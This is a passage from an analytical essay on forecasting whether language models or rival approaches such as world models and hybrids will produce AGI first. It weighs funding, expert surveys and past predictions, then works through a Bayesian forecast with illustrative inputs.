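An approach that gets most of the money will also produce most of the results. The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* reports that LeCun's company has raised $1.03 billion, a huge sum for a start-up without a product. The training runs that Sarma and colleagues expect to settle whether scaling is enough would each cost $10 billion or more, which is at least nearly ten times what LeCun's company has raised.

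If every serious attempt at a hard task has a 20% chance of success, 50 attempts with language models will produce about ten successes, while two attempts with world models have a 64% chance of producing none. Someone who counted successes would conclude that language models are much better, even though the two approaches are equally good in this example. A lack of results should count against an approach only to the extent that people have tried it.

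The computer scientist Sara Hooker described a related problem in her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*. She argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available chips and software rather than because it is better than its rivals. Researchers had worked out the main methods for training neural networks by the end of the 1980s, but the networks' potential only became clear decades later, on graphics chips developed for video games. Transformers suit those chips very well because they can process all the tokens in a training text at once. An agent that learns from a single stream of events, as Sutton wants, has to process them one at a time. If chip makers now design their products around transformers, as Rush expected, transformers' advantage will grow.

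Dividing progress by effort is an imperfect correction because it tends to favor small, little-explored fields. If one approach goes from 10% to 40% on a test for $10 million, and another goes from 80% to 90% for $1 billion, the first has gained 300 times as many points per dollar. But the last few points are often the hardest, and early gains cost less in a field that few people have explored, which was part of Christiano's explanation for EfficientZero. A small field also uses chips, software and ideas that a big one has already paid for. V-JEPA 2's encoder, for example, is a transformer. Large companies also rarely publish what they spend on each approach.

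Others reply that investment reflects informed judgement and so isn't a distortion. Investors and researchers have strong reasons to look for the most promising approach, and many of them know more than an outside forecaster. If world models were clearly better, somebody could make a fortune by backing them. Christiano similarly argued that valuable problems usually attract plenty of people, and that speculative money would flow into anything that might lead to AGI well before it paid off.

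Yudkowsky doubted that investors would recognise the right approach in time. He imagined someone in prehistory who wanted to breed faster cheetahs by copying other animals. That person would have copied falcons and ignored humans, because human intelligence didn't make anyone faster until people were smart enough to build machines. Christiano thought this was a poor analogy because evolution can't copy a competitor or raise money. But investors want products they can sell within a few years, and the best way to build a chatbot may not be the best way to build AGI.

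Investors have seen the same benchmark scores and demonstrations as everyone else. If a forecaster updates on the scores and then updates again because the scores attracted money, she counts them twice. Funding is new evidence only if the investors know things she doesn't, such as unpublished results.

How a forecaster should treat spending depends on the question. To judge whether an approach is sufficient for AGI, she should allow for the effort behind its successes. If she is predicting which approach will get there first, she should count spending as one of the causes, because it pays for more attempts next year.

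## What expert surveys and past predictions are worth

AI researchers may know things that a forecaster doesn't, because many of them have tried methods that failed and never published the results. Their opinions about which approach will produce general intelligence are therefore evidence, but the strength of that evidence depends on how the researchers interpreted the question and how accurate similar predictions have been.

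### What the 76% doubted

The most quoted figure comes from a survey of 475 people by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, for a report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). When asked how likely it was that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI, 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

About two thirds of the respondents worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth of all respondents were students. More than half were in North America. They could choose which topics to answer questions on, and just over 55% chose reasoning, while 31% chose AI with a physical body. If the AGI questions attracted a similar share, the 76% comes from roughly 150 to 260 people who found the subject interesting. The respondents answered before March 2025, when no general language model had yet reached gold-medal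 standard at the Mathematical Olympiad.

Journalists described "current AI approaches" in different ways. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* referred to language models, eWeek's *Billions of Dollars Wasted?* to transformers, and TechSpot to adding computing power and data to current models. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* described a question about whether neural networks alone would be enough. The respondents may well have interpreted the phrase in just as many ways.

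Sutton wants agents that never stop learning, LeCun wants world models and Marcus wants hybrids, but all three could have answered "unlikely". So could someone who expects the first AGI to be a language model with one important addition, such as continual updating of its weights. The 76% is therefore evidence against plain scaling, but it doesn't favour any particular rival.

The answer also depends on what "current" covers. Genewein and colleagues include in today's paradigm pretraining, later training, extra computation while answering and the software around the model. A respondent in 2024 who was thinking only of larger pretrained models could have doubted that they would reach AGI and still had high hopes for models that reason at length. Genewein and colleagues also call forecasts beyond a paradigm shift "quite vacuous", because nobody knows what computing power or data the new methods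 would need. An expert may have good reasons to think the present approach will fail but little idea what will replace it.

The answers to a separate AAAI question do favour one rival, symbolic AI. Of those who answered, 61.8% thought that human-level reasoning would need at least 50% symbolic AI techniques, and 24.8% thought it would need 75% or more. But it isn't clear what the percentage measures. If a language model writes a short Python program to work out a mortgage payment, the program does all the arithmetic and the network does everything else. One respondent might call that system half symbolic, while another might call it a neural network that uses a symbolic tool.

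Brodsky's *Beyond big models* reports the reaction of Francesca Rossi, who was president of the association when it ran the survey. She thinks AGI would need neural networks combined with structured reasoning. Her main example was that models could solve Olympiad problems and still fail at sums a schoolchild can do. Rossi's view is informed, but she has a stake in the question because she works at IBM, which backs hybrids as a path to AGI.

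Most large surveys ask when AGI will arrive rather than which approach will produce it, but they show how unstable expert answers can be. According to Sarma and colleagues, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer, to 2047, between two surveys held a year apart. In the later survey, the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. That 69-year gap is long, even if companies would be slow to adopt such machines. Reframing a question without changing the definition can also move the answer by 10 to 15 years. Answers to a vague question about "approaches" are probably no more reliable.

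### What researchers thought their colleagues believed

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a better-designed survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI concerned with language. The survey ran in May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT was released. Its results cover 327 researchers who had each published at least two papers in the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of those who qualified. The sample over-represented Americans and under-represented researchers in China and India.

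The survey asked whether scaled-up versions of established techniques, with the computing power and data that could exist this century, would be enough to solve "any important real-world problem or application in NLP". Respondents then estimated what share of their colleagues would agree, choosing from five ranges such as 20–40%. *Survey of NLP Researchers*, an online summary of the results, reports that only 17% of respondents agreed, but that they expected 47% of their colleagues to.

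Even people inside the field were badly wrong about what the field believed. Michael and colleagues suggest this happens because researchers learn about each other's views from like-minded friends and from social media, where prominent and controversial people get the most attention. Someone who follows a dozen famous advocates of scaling could easily think half the profession agrees with them. A forecaster who relies on her impression of what experts think has the same problem and even less contact with ordinary researchers.

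It is harder to say whether the 83% who didn't agree were wrong. Language models have improved greatly since 2022, but the statement covered every important problem, so a single exception would make it false, and its deadline is the end of the century. Models that reason at length also depend on large-scale training with verifiable rewards, which a strict reader might not count as an established technique in 2022.

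The same survey found respondents almost evenly split on whether built-in linguistic structure, such as explicit grammar, would be necessary for some important applications. Today's leading language models do very well without it. This is some evidence against those who said yes, but they could still point to an application that remains unsolved. When asked where the most influential advances of the next ten years would come from, respondents most often chose better-defined problems and tasks, though they had expected their colleagues to choose hardware and data.

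### Byrnes on transformers

Surveys rarely record respondents' reasons, so individual predictions can be more useful. In *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?* (2020), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes explained in some detail what he thought larger versions of GPT-3 might never do.

He accepted the Bitter Lesson but pointed out that it doesn't imply that every general method will solve every problem given enough computation. For instance, a network could in principle learn to imitate AlphaZero's tree search, but he guessed that the imitation might be a million times less efficient than a program written for the purpose. He suspected that human thought also depends on a kind of search, in which the brain tries out many small models of what might be going on until some fit together, and that a transformer might only imitate the results.

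He expected a transformer to need far too many examples to add a new concept permanently to its knowledge, so it couldn't get more than a few steps beyond the ideas that people already use. He also thought it couldn't improve an answer by thinking for longer, because its number of layers is fixed, and that it would behave strangely in unfamiliar situations, where the imitation broke down.

Developers found a simple remedy for the second weakness, which was to train models to make good use of written reasoning. When a model writes out its reasoning, each new token becomes part of the input for the next pass through the layers, so the same layers can work on a problem thousands of times. Byrnes was right that a single pass is limited, since base models still do badly on Chollet's puzzles, but he was wrong to treat this limit as a barrier for transformers in general.

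He has done better on the first weakness, since today's models are still weak at continual learning. Genewein and colleagues list a related possible obstacle to further scaling, which is that a system trained on human concepts may be unable to form new ones from raw data. The third weakness is too vague to score. He also correctly predicted that GPT-3 probably lacked vision and a reward signal only because OpenAI hadn't got round to adding them.

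Byrnes had "very low confidence" in all this and almost deleted the essay. In 2023 he added a note telling readers not to assume he still agreed with most of it. Counting the essay as a confident forecast that failed would be unfair. The note isn't evidence that every point was wrong, because he didn't say which ones he had dropped.

### Marcus and LeCun on language models

Marcus's warnings date back to when deep learning was mainly used to recognise pictures. In a talk summarised in O'Reilly's *AI needs a training reboot*, he argued that general AI might need other paradigms for common sense, planning, analogy and reasoning. His March 2022 Nautilus essay, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", included the example of a system that mistook an overturned bus on a snowy road for a snowplough.

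The title of Gary Marcus's March 2022 essay, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", was wrong as a prediction about progress. ChatGPT appeared eight months later, and language models have since learned to do much of the reasoning that Marcus thought might need a different paradigm.

Marcus's claims about reliability have better support. Three years after his essay, AAAI called factual accuracy and trustworthiness the largest topic in AI research, and reported that most scientists didn't expect a solution soon. Hybrids have also had successes. Scientific American describes a system that uses a neural network to recognise objects and a symbolic program to reason about where they are. It reached 99% accuracy with a tenth of the 700,000 training examples that a pure network would have needed. That supports Marcus's claim that rules can reduce the amount of training data needed, although questions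 about red balls and green cubes suit rules unusually well.

Some of Marcus's evidence was out of date when he used it. In a 2023 paper, he and Doug Lenat, who had spent decades writing common-sense facts in a logical language, described asking GPT-3 to translate an English question into that language. The result looked right at first but contained serious errors, including a statement that the thing touching a blue object was a date. GPT-3 was three years old by then. The test showed what GPT-3 couldn't do, but a later model would have been better evidence about the approach.

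LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman in January 2022 that a language model, however large, would never learn that pushing a table also moves an object on it, because this is too obvious for any text to explain. The claim was unusually easy to check, and little more than a year later ordinary chatbots could say what would happen to the object. Evidently, people write enough about spilled coffee and moving house for a model to work it out. A language model has since planned its way through unfamiliar games, which is evidence against LeCun's more recent claim that such models can't predict the consequences of actions.

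These failures don't refute his main view. Knowing that a cup moves with a table is very different from carrying the cup, and robots remain far behind people at housework. But he gave a specific reason for thinking text was insufficient, the reason implied a specific failure, and the failure didn't happen. A forecaster should put less trust in the same reason when he applies it to other physical knowledge. He may also have been too pessimistic about one of his rivals. Scientific American reports that he has called neurosymbolic methods "incompatible" with neural-network learning, yet AlphaGeometry combined the two successfully. (He may have meant only that the usual training method can't adjust a fixed rule, which is true.)

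### Two cases that aren't about scepticism

Christiano put the probability of an AI winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. An AI did win gold, and *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the technology, says the result also surprised the world of mathematics. Such forecasts can be scored with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Christiano scores 0.92², or 0.85, and Yudkowsky at most 0.84², or 0.71. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

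This doesn't show that 8% was a foolish estimate, because about one in twelve of the events Christiano puts at 8% should happen if his probabilities are accurate, and a single event is too few to judge whether they are. It is more worrying that both men took AI progress very seriously, followed it closely and still thought the result unlikely.

The other case is the common belief in the late 2010s that game-playing agents would lead to AGI. DeepMind moved from Go to StarCraft. In 2016 OpenAI released Universe, a collection of more than a thousand games and other computer environments in which it hoped to train a single flexible agent. The first broadly capable systems came instead from predicting text, which looked like a side project at the time.

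Supporters of game-playing agents were wrong about what would come first but partly right about the method, since reward training later became the second stage of training language models. Few of them had written down a probability, so this case is better evidence of where laboratories put their effort than of how confident anyone was.

### What the record supports

The record, including Chollet's predictions, has about half a dozen cases, and they aren't independent. One development, models that reason at length, led to the medal that surprised Christiano and Yudkowsky, remedied the second weakness Byrnes identified, and produced the breakthrough on Chollet's puzzles. Anyone who didn't foresee it would have been wrong several times.

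The cases are also far from a random sample. People remember a prediction when it fails in an amusing way or when its author is famous. The form of the claims adds a subtler bias. "A language model will never do this" has no deadline, so events can only prove it wrong. If a sceptic makes ten such claims and three fail, the other seven remain unsettled, and a list of settled cases will contain only his mistakes. Optimists' claims of the form "AI will do this by 2021" have the opposite problem. They can be proved right early, but many become famous only after the date has passed.

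Some optimistic predictions about AI have failed. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still employ plenty of radiologists. Several companies promised widespread driverless cars years before any such service was common. In both cases, a high test score wasn't enough, because the system also had to be reliable and fit into an existing business.

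Forecasters seem to err in different directions on different questions. People have tended to predict that language models would pass particular tests later than they did, and that AI would take over whole occupations sooner than it has. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, provides broader evidence of the first error. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), it reported that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

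That finding is more useful than another anecdote because the experts gave their forecasts in advance and the institute didn't choose them for being wrong. But experts who underestimate progress on benchmarks don't necessarily underestimate progress toward AGI. The same institute's experts gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives this century, under a definition that requires a system to beat most professionals at almost all non-physical work. A forecaster who moved that date earlier because of the benchmark errors would be assuming that tests and jobs are the same sort of problem, and the radiologists' experience is a reason to doubt that.

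No approach has produced AGI, so the central claim of Marcus, LeCun and Chollet, that language models aren't enough, has not been disproved. Their track record so far consists of their smaller predictions.

### From an opinion to a likelihood ratio

An expert's doubt is evidence only if she is more likely to express it when it is justified. A forecaster can estimate this from the expert's past claims, ideally ones with deadlines. She divides the things the expert was asked about into those that language models still couldn't do at the deadline and those they could. Then she compares how often the expert had doubted each kind:

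likelihood ratio = share of real failures she doubted ÷ share of successes she doubted

With so few claims, the raw shares are unreliable. Laplace's rule helps here too. The forecaster adds one to the number of doubts and two to the number of cases before dividing. Suppose two invented critics, Ana and Ben, each judged ten tasks, of which language models failed four and managed six:

| | Doubted, of the 4 failures | Doubted, of the 6 successes | Likelihood ratio |
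|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 3 | (5/6) ÷ (4/8) = 1.67 |
| Ben | 4 | 6 | (5/6) ÷ (7/8) = 0.95 |

Ana and Ben both foresaw every failure, but Ben doubted all ten tasks, so his doubts contain almost no information, even though they may well have made him the more famous of the two. An enthusiast who expected all ten to succeed would be equally uninformative. Ana can tell hard tasks from easy ones to some extent, so her doubt that the language-model route can reach AGI is worth knowing about.

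The critic's ten tasks were much smaller than AGI, so the forecaster applies a comparability weight, say 0.3, which shrinks the ratio from 1.67 to 1.17. If the forecaster had given the route a 60% chance of being sufficient, the odds fall from 1.5 to 1.29, and the probability to about 56%. Ten small predictions, even from a good critic, can't justify a change much larger than these four percentage points.

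Interpreting surveys requires even more restraint. If 100 people answered a question like AAAI's, with 76 doubters and 24 believers, a forecaster might give each answer a ratio of 1.2 in its own direction. The believers would cancel out 24 of the doubters, and multiplying the ratios of the remaining 52 would give 1.2^52, or about 13,000 to 1 against scaling. This is absurd, because the respondents read the same papers, use the same models and talk to one another, so their answers are not independent.

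She should treat the whole survey as one observation instead. She might think there was a 60% chance of a result like this if scaling current approaches can't reach AGI, and a 45% chance if it can. The second figure is high because many academics work on methods that successful scaling would make less important, and because language researchers were already sceptical in 2022. The ratio of 1.33 would lower a 60% estimate that scaling can reach AGI to 53%. That estimate has to be about plain scaling, since the survey didn't ask about extended language models or which approach will come first.

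Experts' interests affect the ratio in the same way. Amodei would probably speak well of language models, and LeCun of world models, whether or not their approaches were going to work, so their endorsements should get ratios close to 1. A concession is more informative. For example, Hassabis puts the chance that one or two big ideas are missing at about 50%, and he has less to gain from saying so because his company has invested heavily in language models.

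If an expert gives an argument for a view, the forecaster should judge the argument and give little weight to the expert's belief in it. LeCun's argument about the table was worth taking seriously in 2022 because anyone could follow and test it. Once the forecaster has taken the test's result into account, LeCun's continued confidence is very little further evidence.

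## A worked forecast from start to finish

The example below starts with the probability that the language-model route is sufficient for AGI and ends with the probability that it produces AGI first. All the inputs are invented to show how the method works, so the results are not estimates of what will happen.

Anything that needs a new core learning method counts here as a new approach, including a language model modified to update its weights continually.

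### Step 1: choose a prior

The forecaster gives sufficiency a prior of 50%, or odds of 1. Sarma and colleagues think both optimists and sceptics about near-term AGI hold defensible positions, so an even split is a reasonable start. It also simplifies the arithmetic, because the posterior odds then equal the combined likelihood ratio.

### Step 2: update on three results

She considers three results and gives each one a likelihood ratio and a comparability weight, which she applies as an exponent.

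| Result | Likelihood ratio | Weight | Ratio after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad success of general systems | 4 | 0.8 | 3.03 |
| Weak physical learning | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.57 |
| Self-play in board games | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.08 |

She thinks that one trained model writing code, proving theorems and drafting letters is four times as likely if the route is sufficient as if it isn't, and that the slow progress of robots is half as likely. AlphaZero wasn't a language model, but language models also learn from rewards, so its success is slight evidence in their favor. She gives it a low weight because board games are so unlike most cognitive work.

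Multiplying the three weighted ratios gives odds of 1.89, and 1.89 ÷ 2.89 is a probability of 65%.

With every weight set to 1, the odds would be 4 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 3, which would raise her forecast from 65% to 75%. Most of that increase comes from the board games. Giving full weight to them alone would raise the forecast to 72%, while giving it only to the other two results would raise it to 68%. At a weight of 0.2, the board games add two percentage points. A forecaster who forgets to discount narrow evidence can therefore become much more confident because of a result that is weak evidence about office work.

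Halving all three weights gives 58%, but changing them separately can shift the forecast more. AGI is defined here by cognitive work, so she could argue that clumsy robots deserve a weight of only 0.3, which would raise her forecast to 73%. An admirer of LeCun might keep the robots at 0.8 and give the broad success 0.3, because people wrote the text that the models learned from. His forecast would be 49%. The two agree on every result and likelihood ratio, and differ only on how relevant the results are.

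### Step 3: turn sufficiency into arrival

A sufficient approach might not be the first to produce AGI, so the forecaster also needs to estimate how long each approach would take. She assumes a median wait of five years for the language-model route, if it is sufficient, and 12 years for a new approach, whether or not language models are sufficient. She gives each a constant yearly chance of success, about 12.9% for the language-model route and 5.6% for a new approach. She also assumes that AGI will arrive eventually.

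*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, gives some reasons to expect the current approach to keep improving for about five years. Computing power, data and algorithmic efficiency could plausibly keep growing at recent rates until 2030. By then, a training run could use 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4's. This doesn't imply that AGI will arrive by 2030, but it makes AGI arriving soon more plausible if the current approach is sufficient to produce it.

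The 12-year median lies between the Lindy rule's figures for the transformer and for deep learning. The DeepMind report explains why a new approach might take longer. Companies have built data centres and trained engineers for the current one, and switching could leave them with expensive equipment they can't use. Research on alternatives is riskier and takes longer to produce returns. But as training costs rise, a cheaper alternative becomes more attractive. The report's "current paradigm" is also broad enough to include AlphaGo, so these arguments distinguish language models from experience-first learning less than they seem to.

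With a constant yearly chance, an approach's rate of arrival is ln 2 divided by its median wait. If the language-model route is sufficient, its chance of arriving first is its own rate divided by the sum of the two rates. The ln 2 cancels, leaving

chance of being first, if sufficient = (1/5) ÷ (1/5 + 1/12) = 12/17 = 0.71

If language models are sufficient for AGI, the odds are 12 to 5 that they reach it first, regardless of when that happens. That is a probability of 0.71, and multiplying it by the probability of sufficiency gives 0.65 × 0.71 = 0.46. The remaining 54% is a 35% chance that they aren't sufficient and a 19% chance that they are but something else gets there first. In this example, language models are probably sufficient for AGI but probably won't be the first to reach it.

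The answer changes if AGI arrives within five years. If the route is sufficient, the chance that neither approach succeeds in that time is 0.5 × 2^(−5/12), or 37.5%, so the chance of AGI is 62.5%. If the route isn't sufficient, only a new approach can succeed, and the chance is 25.1%. The overall chance of AGI within five years is therefore

0.654 × 0.625 + 0.346 × 0.251 = 0.409 + 0.087 = 0.496

The route is sufficient in 0.409 ÷ 0.496, or 82%, of the cases where AGI arrives that soon. It comes first in 12/17, or 71%, of those, and therefore in 0.82 × 0.71, or 58%, of all cases where AGI arrives that soon.

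An early date does not change the 12-to-5 odds between two approaches that both work. It favours language models because early arrival is evidence that they are sufficient, much as a parcel that arrives the next morning was probably sent by express post. The effect fades with later deadlines:

| AGI arrives within | Chance of this | Language-model route first, if so |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 25% | 60% |
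| 5 years | 50% | 58% |
| 10 years | 71% | 56% |
| 20 years | 88% | 52% |
| Any time | 100% | 46% |

Five years without AGI would have the opposite effect, lowering the probability that language models are sufficient from 65% to 49% and the chance that they will produce AGI first to 34%. The chance of AGI in the following year would also fall, from 13.6% today to 11.5%, even though each approach's own yearly chance stays the same.

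*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) describes the same effect in AI agents, which seem less likely to fail per minute as a task goes on. This could happen even if each task's failure rate stayed constant, because agents fail early on the hardest tasks, leaving mostly easier ones among the long runs. Similarly, a falling yearly chance of AGI wouldn't show that the problem was getting harder.

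### Step 4: vary the inputs

Forecasts of this kind can depend heavily on a single guess. Sarma and colleagues point out that modest changes to the assumptions about the brain in Cotra's model can move its predicted date by decades. The forecaster can look for such guesses by changing one input at a time. To keep the comparison fair, she halves and doubles each input except the weights, which can't go above 1. For the prior, she halves and doubles the odds.

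| Input and its two values | Language-model route first, at any time | First, if AGI arrives within 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Prior: 33% or 67% | 34% or 56% | 50% or 64% |
| Ratio for broad success: 2 or 8 | 37% or 54% | 52% or 63% |
| Ratio for physical learning: 0.25 or 1 | 37% or 54% | 52% or 63% |
| Ratio for board games: 0.75 or 3 | 44% or 48% | 57% or 60% |
| All weights: halved or set to 1 | 41% or 53% | 55% or 62% |
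| Median wait, language models: 10 or 2.5 years | 36% or 54% | 43% or 71% |
| Median wait, new approach: 6 or 24 years | 36% or 54% | 41% or 74% |

The prior matters most for the question without a deadline, but the waiting times matter almost as much. For the five-year question, the waiting times matter far more than anything else. A forecaster with limited time should probably think about how soon a rival could be ready rather than refine her view of AlphaZero.

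The wait for a new approach depends partly on whether she counts extended language models as one. If continual learning is the only missing piece, developers could add it to existing models, and 12 years may be far too long. A median of six years would lower the language-model route's chance of being first to 36%. If extended models instead counted as part of the language-model route, adding continual learning would raise that route's chance.

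Some people would reject the 65%. In a comment on Zvi's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), Thane Ruthenis gave language models about a 20% chance of scaling to a transformative technology. His figure already reflects the evidence, so it should replace the 65% rather than the prior. The route's chance of being first would then be 14%, or 27% if AGI arrives within five years.

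Changing one number at a time can't reveal a mistake in the structure of the model. The forecaster assumed that the wait for a new approach doesn't depend on how well language models are doing. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* gives a reason to doubt this. It argues that if scaling stalled, the big companies would spend a few months trying proposals they already had, and progress would continue from where it had stopped. A new approach would then arrive sooner if language models failed than if they kept succeeding.

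Suppose the competition's median wait is six years if the language-model route isn't sufficient and 24 years if it is. The language-model route's overall chance of coming first rises from 46% to 54%, because it has less competition when it works. If AGI arrives within five years, its chance of having come first hardly changes, from 58% to 59%, because early arrival is now weaker evidence than before that language models are sufficient.

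### Step 5: write down what would change the forecast

The forecaster should now decide which results would change her mind, before she sees them. Sarma and colleagues suggest monitoring five areas: reasoning on unfamiliar tasks, automation of AI research, economic value, spending on computing power, and abilities that matter for national security. Reasoning, research automation and computing spending are the most useful here, because the other two are weak evidence about which approach will produce AGI. Economic value mainly shows how fast AI is spreading, and security tests show how dangerous it is.

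Sarma and colleagues also suggest two events that should make people reconsider long timelines. One is AI finishing software projects that last several weeks without help, and the other is AI automating more than half of AI research. The forecaster turns the first into a question with a deadline at the end of 2027 and adds two more:

| Result | Chance if the route is sufficient | Chance if it isn't | Route first, if this happens | Route first, if it doesn't |
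|---|---|---|---|---|
| A language model completes most of a set of unpublished software projects, each several weeks long | 60% | 30% | 56% | 37% |
| A language model does a firm's bookkeeping for three months without retraining and stops repeating corrected mistakes | 60% | 15% | 62% | 33% |
| The first training run costing $10 billion or more brings clear gains on long, unfamiliar tasks | 85% | 50% | 54% | 26% |

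For the software projects, the likelihood ratio of 2 raises the odds of sufficiency from 1.89 to 3.78, a probability of 79%. Multiplying that by 12/17 gives 56%. These likelihoods are already about AGI, so they need no comparability weight. The third question is cancelled if nobody completes such a run in time.

A disappointing $10 billion run would move her forecast by 20 points, while a good run would move it by only eight, because even sceptics expect some progress from so much money. The three results aren't independent, since a model that can manage a long software project can probably also learn a firm's bookkeeping, so she shouldn't multiply their ratios.

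Suppose she also sees a 10% chance that, by the same deadline, a system trained with little human text will match the best language models at ordinary office work. If that happened, her median wait for a new approach would drop to six years, and the language-model route's chance of coming first would fall from 46% to 36%. If it didn't happen, that chance would rise to 47%. Each of the next two years without AGI would also lower the 46% by about two points.

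Automated AI research is harder to interpret. If it halved both waiting times, the chance of AGI within five years would rise from 50% to 71%, but the language-model route's overall chance of coming first would stay at 46%, because that chance depends only on the ratio of the two waits. Automation might speed up the language-model route more, or the language models doing the research might help develop a different approach that replaces them. Sarma and colleagues warn that companies may need more automation just to keep up the current pace, and that most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves.

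Indicators also go out of date quickly. The table in Sarma and colleagues' report lists leading models as well below expert level on ARC-AGI-2, but according to another chapter, one model had scored about 85% by February 2026. The forecaster should replace a test once most models do well on it.

Sarma and colleagues advise against using indicators as "trip wires" that automatically set off a policy. Thresholds are hard to choose in advance, and AI has already passed several that once seemed remarkable without much change in policy. But committing to a new probability doesn't require committing to a policy. A government could accept that the forecast had moved to 62% and still decide to keep its current policies.

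### The objection of false precision

The 46% comes from multiplying several guesses together, so the second digit suggests more precision than the forecaster has, and she should report the result as "a bit under half". She should keep the exact figures in her notes so that other people can find the guess they disagree with and see how much it affects the result.

The forecaster could give a range instead. Nicholas Carlini argues in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* that people should have wide margins of error about language models. The route's chance of coming first is 18% if she sets the prior and both waiting times to their less favourable values in the sensitivity table, and 72% if she sets all three to their more favourable values.

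Giving that range is more honest than giving a single number, but its ends are just as invented as the 46%. Evidence may also do little to narrow a range. If she allows any prior from 20% to 80%, the three results in Step 2 leave her with a probability of sufficiency anywhere from 32% to 88%. A prior range of 0% to 100% would stay the same whatever she learned. A forecast of "between 18% and 72%" is also hard to score, since almost any outcome would seem compatible with it.

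The other alternative is to plan for several futures without deciding which is most likely. Sarma and colleagues recommend using AGI forecasts to organise scenarios, just as defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants face an invented AI crisis and recommend a course of action to the US president. For research planning, the Computing Community Consortium's *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (2025) describes several possible successors to today's methods, partly to correct the impression that "AI is done, except for the scaling".

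Scenarios help expose plans that depend on a single future. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* bases its safety plans on the current paradigm continuing and considers what would happen if it didn't. If progress stalled, many of the plans would matter less, but so would the dangers they address. A new paradigm would be much worse, because many of the plans would no longer fit and the dangers would remain. It therefore deserves more preparation than a stall if the two are equally likely.

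A funder dividing a budget between scenarios needs to know how likely each one is. Suppose a foundation can spend $10 million now on safety research that will be useful only if something other than the language-model route produces the first AGI. In that case, doing the research early will save $50 million. The spending is worthwhile if the chance is above 10 ÷ 50, or 20%. The worked forecast puts the chance at 54%, with a wide range of 28% to 82%, so the foundation should fund the research at any figure in that range. If the saving were only $20 million, the threshold would be 50%, which falls inside the range, so the foundation would have good reason to learn more about the prior and the waiting times before spending the money.
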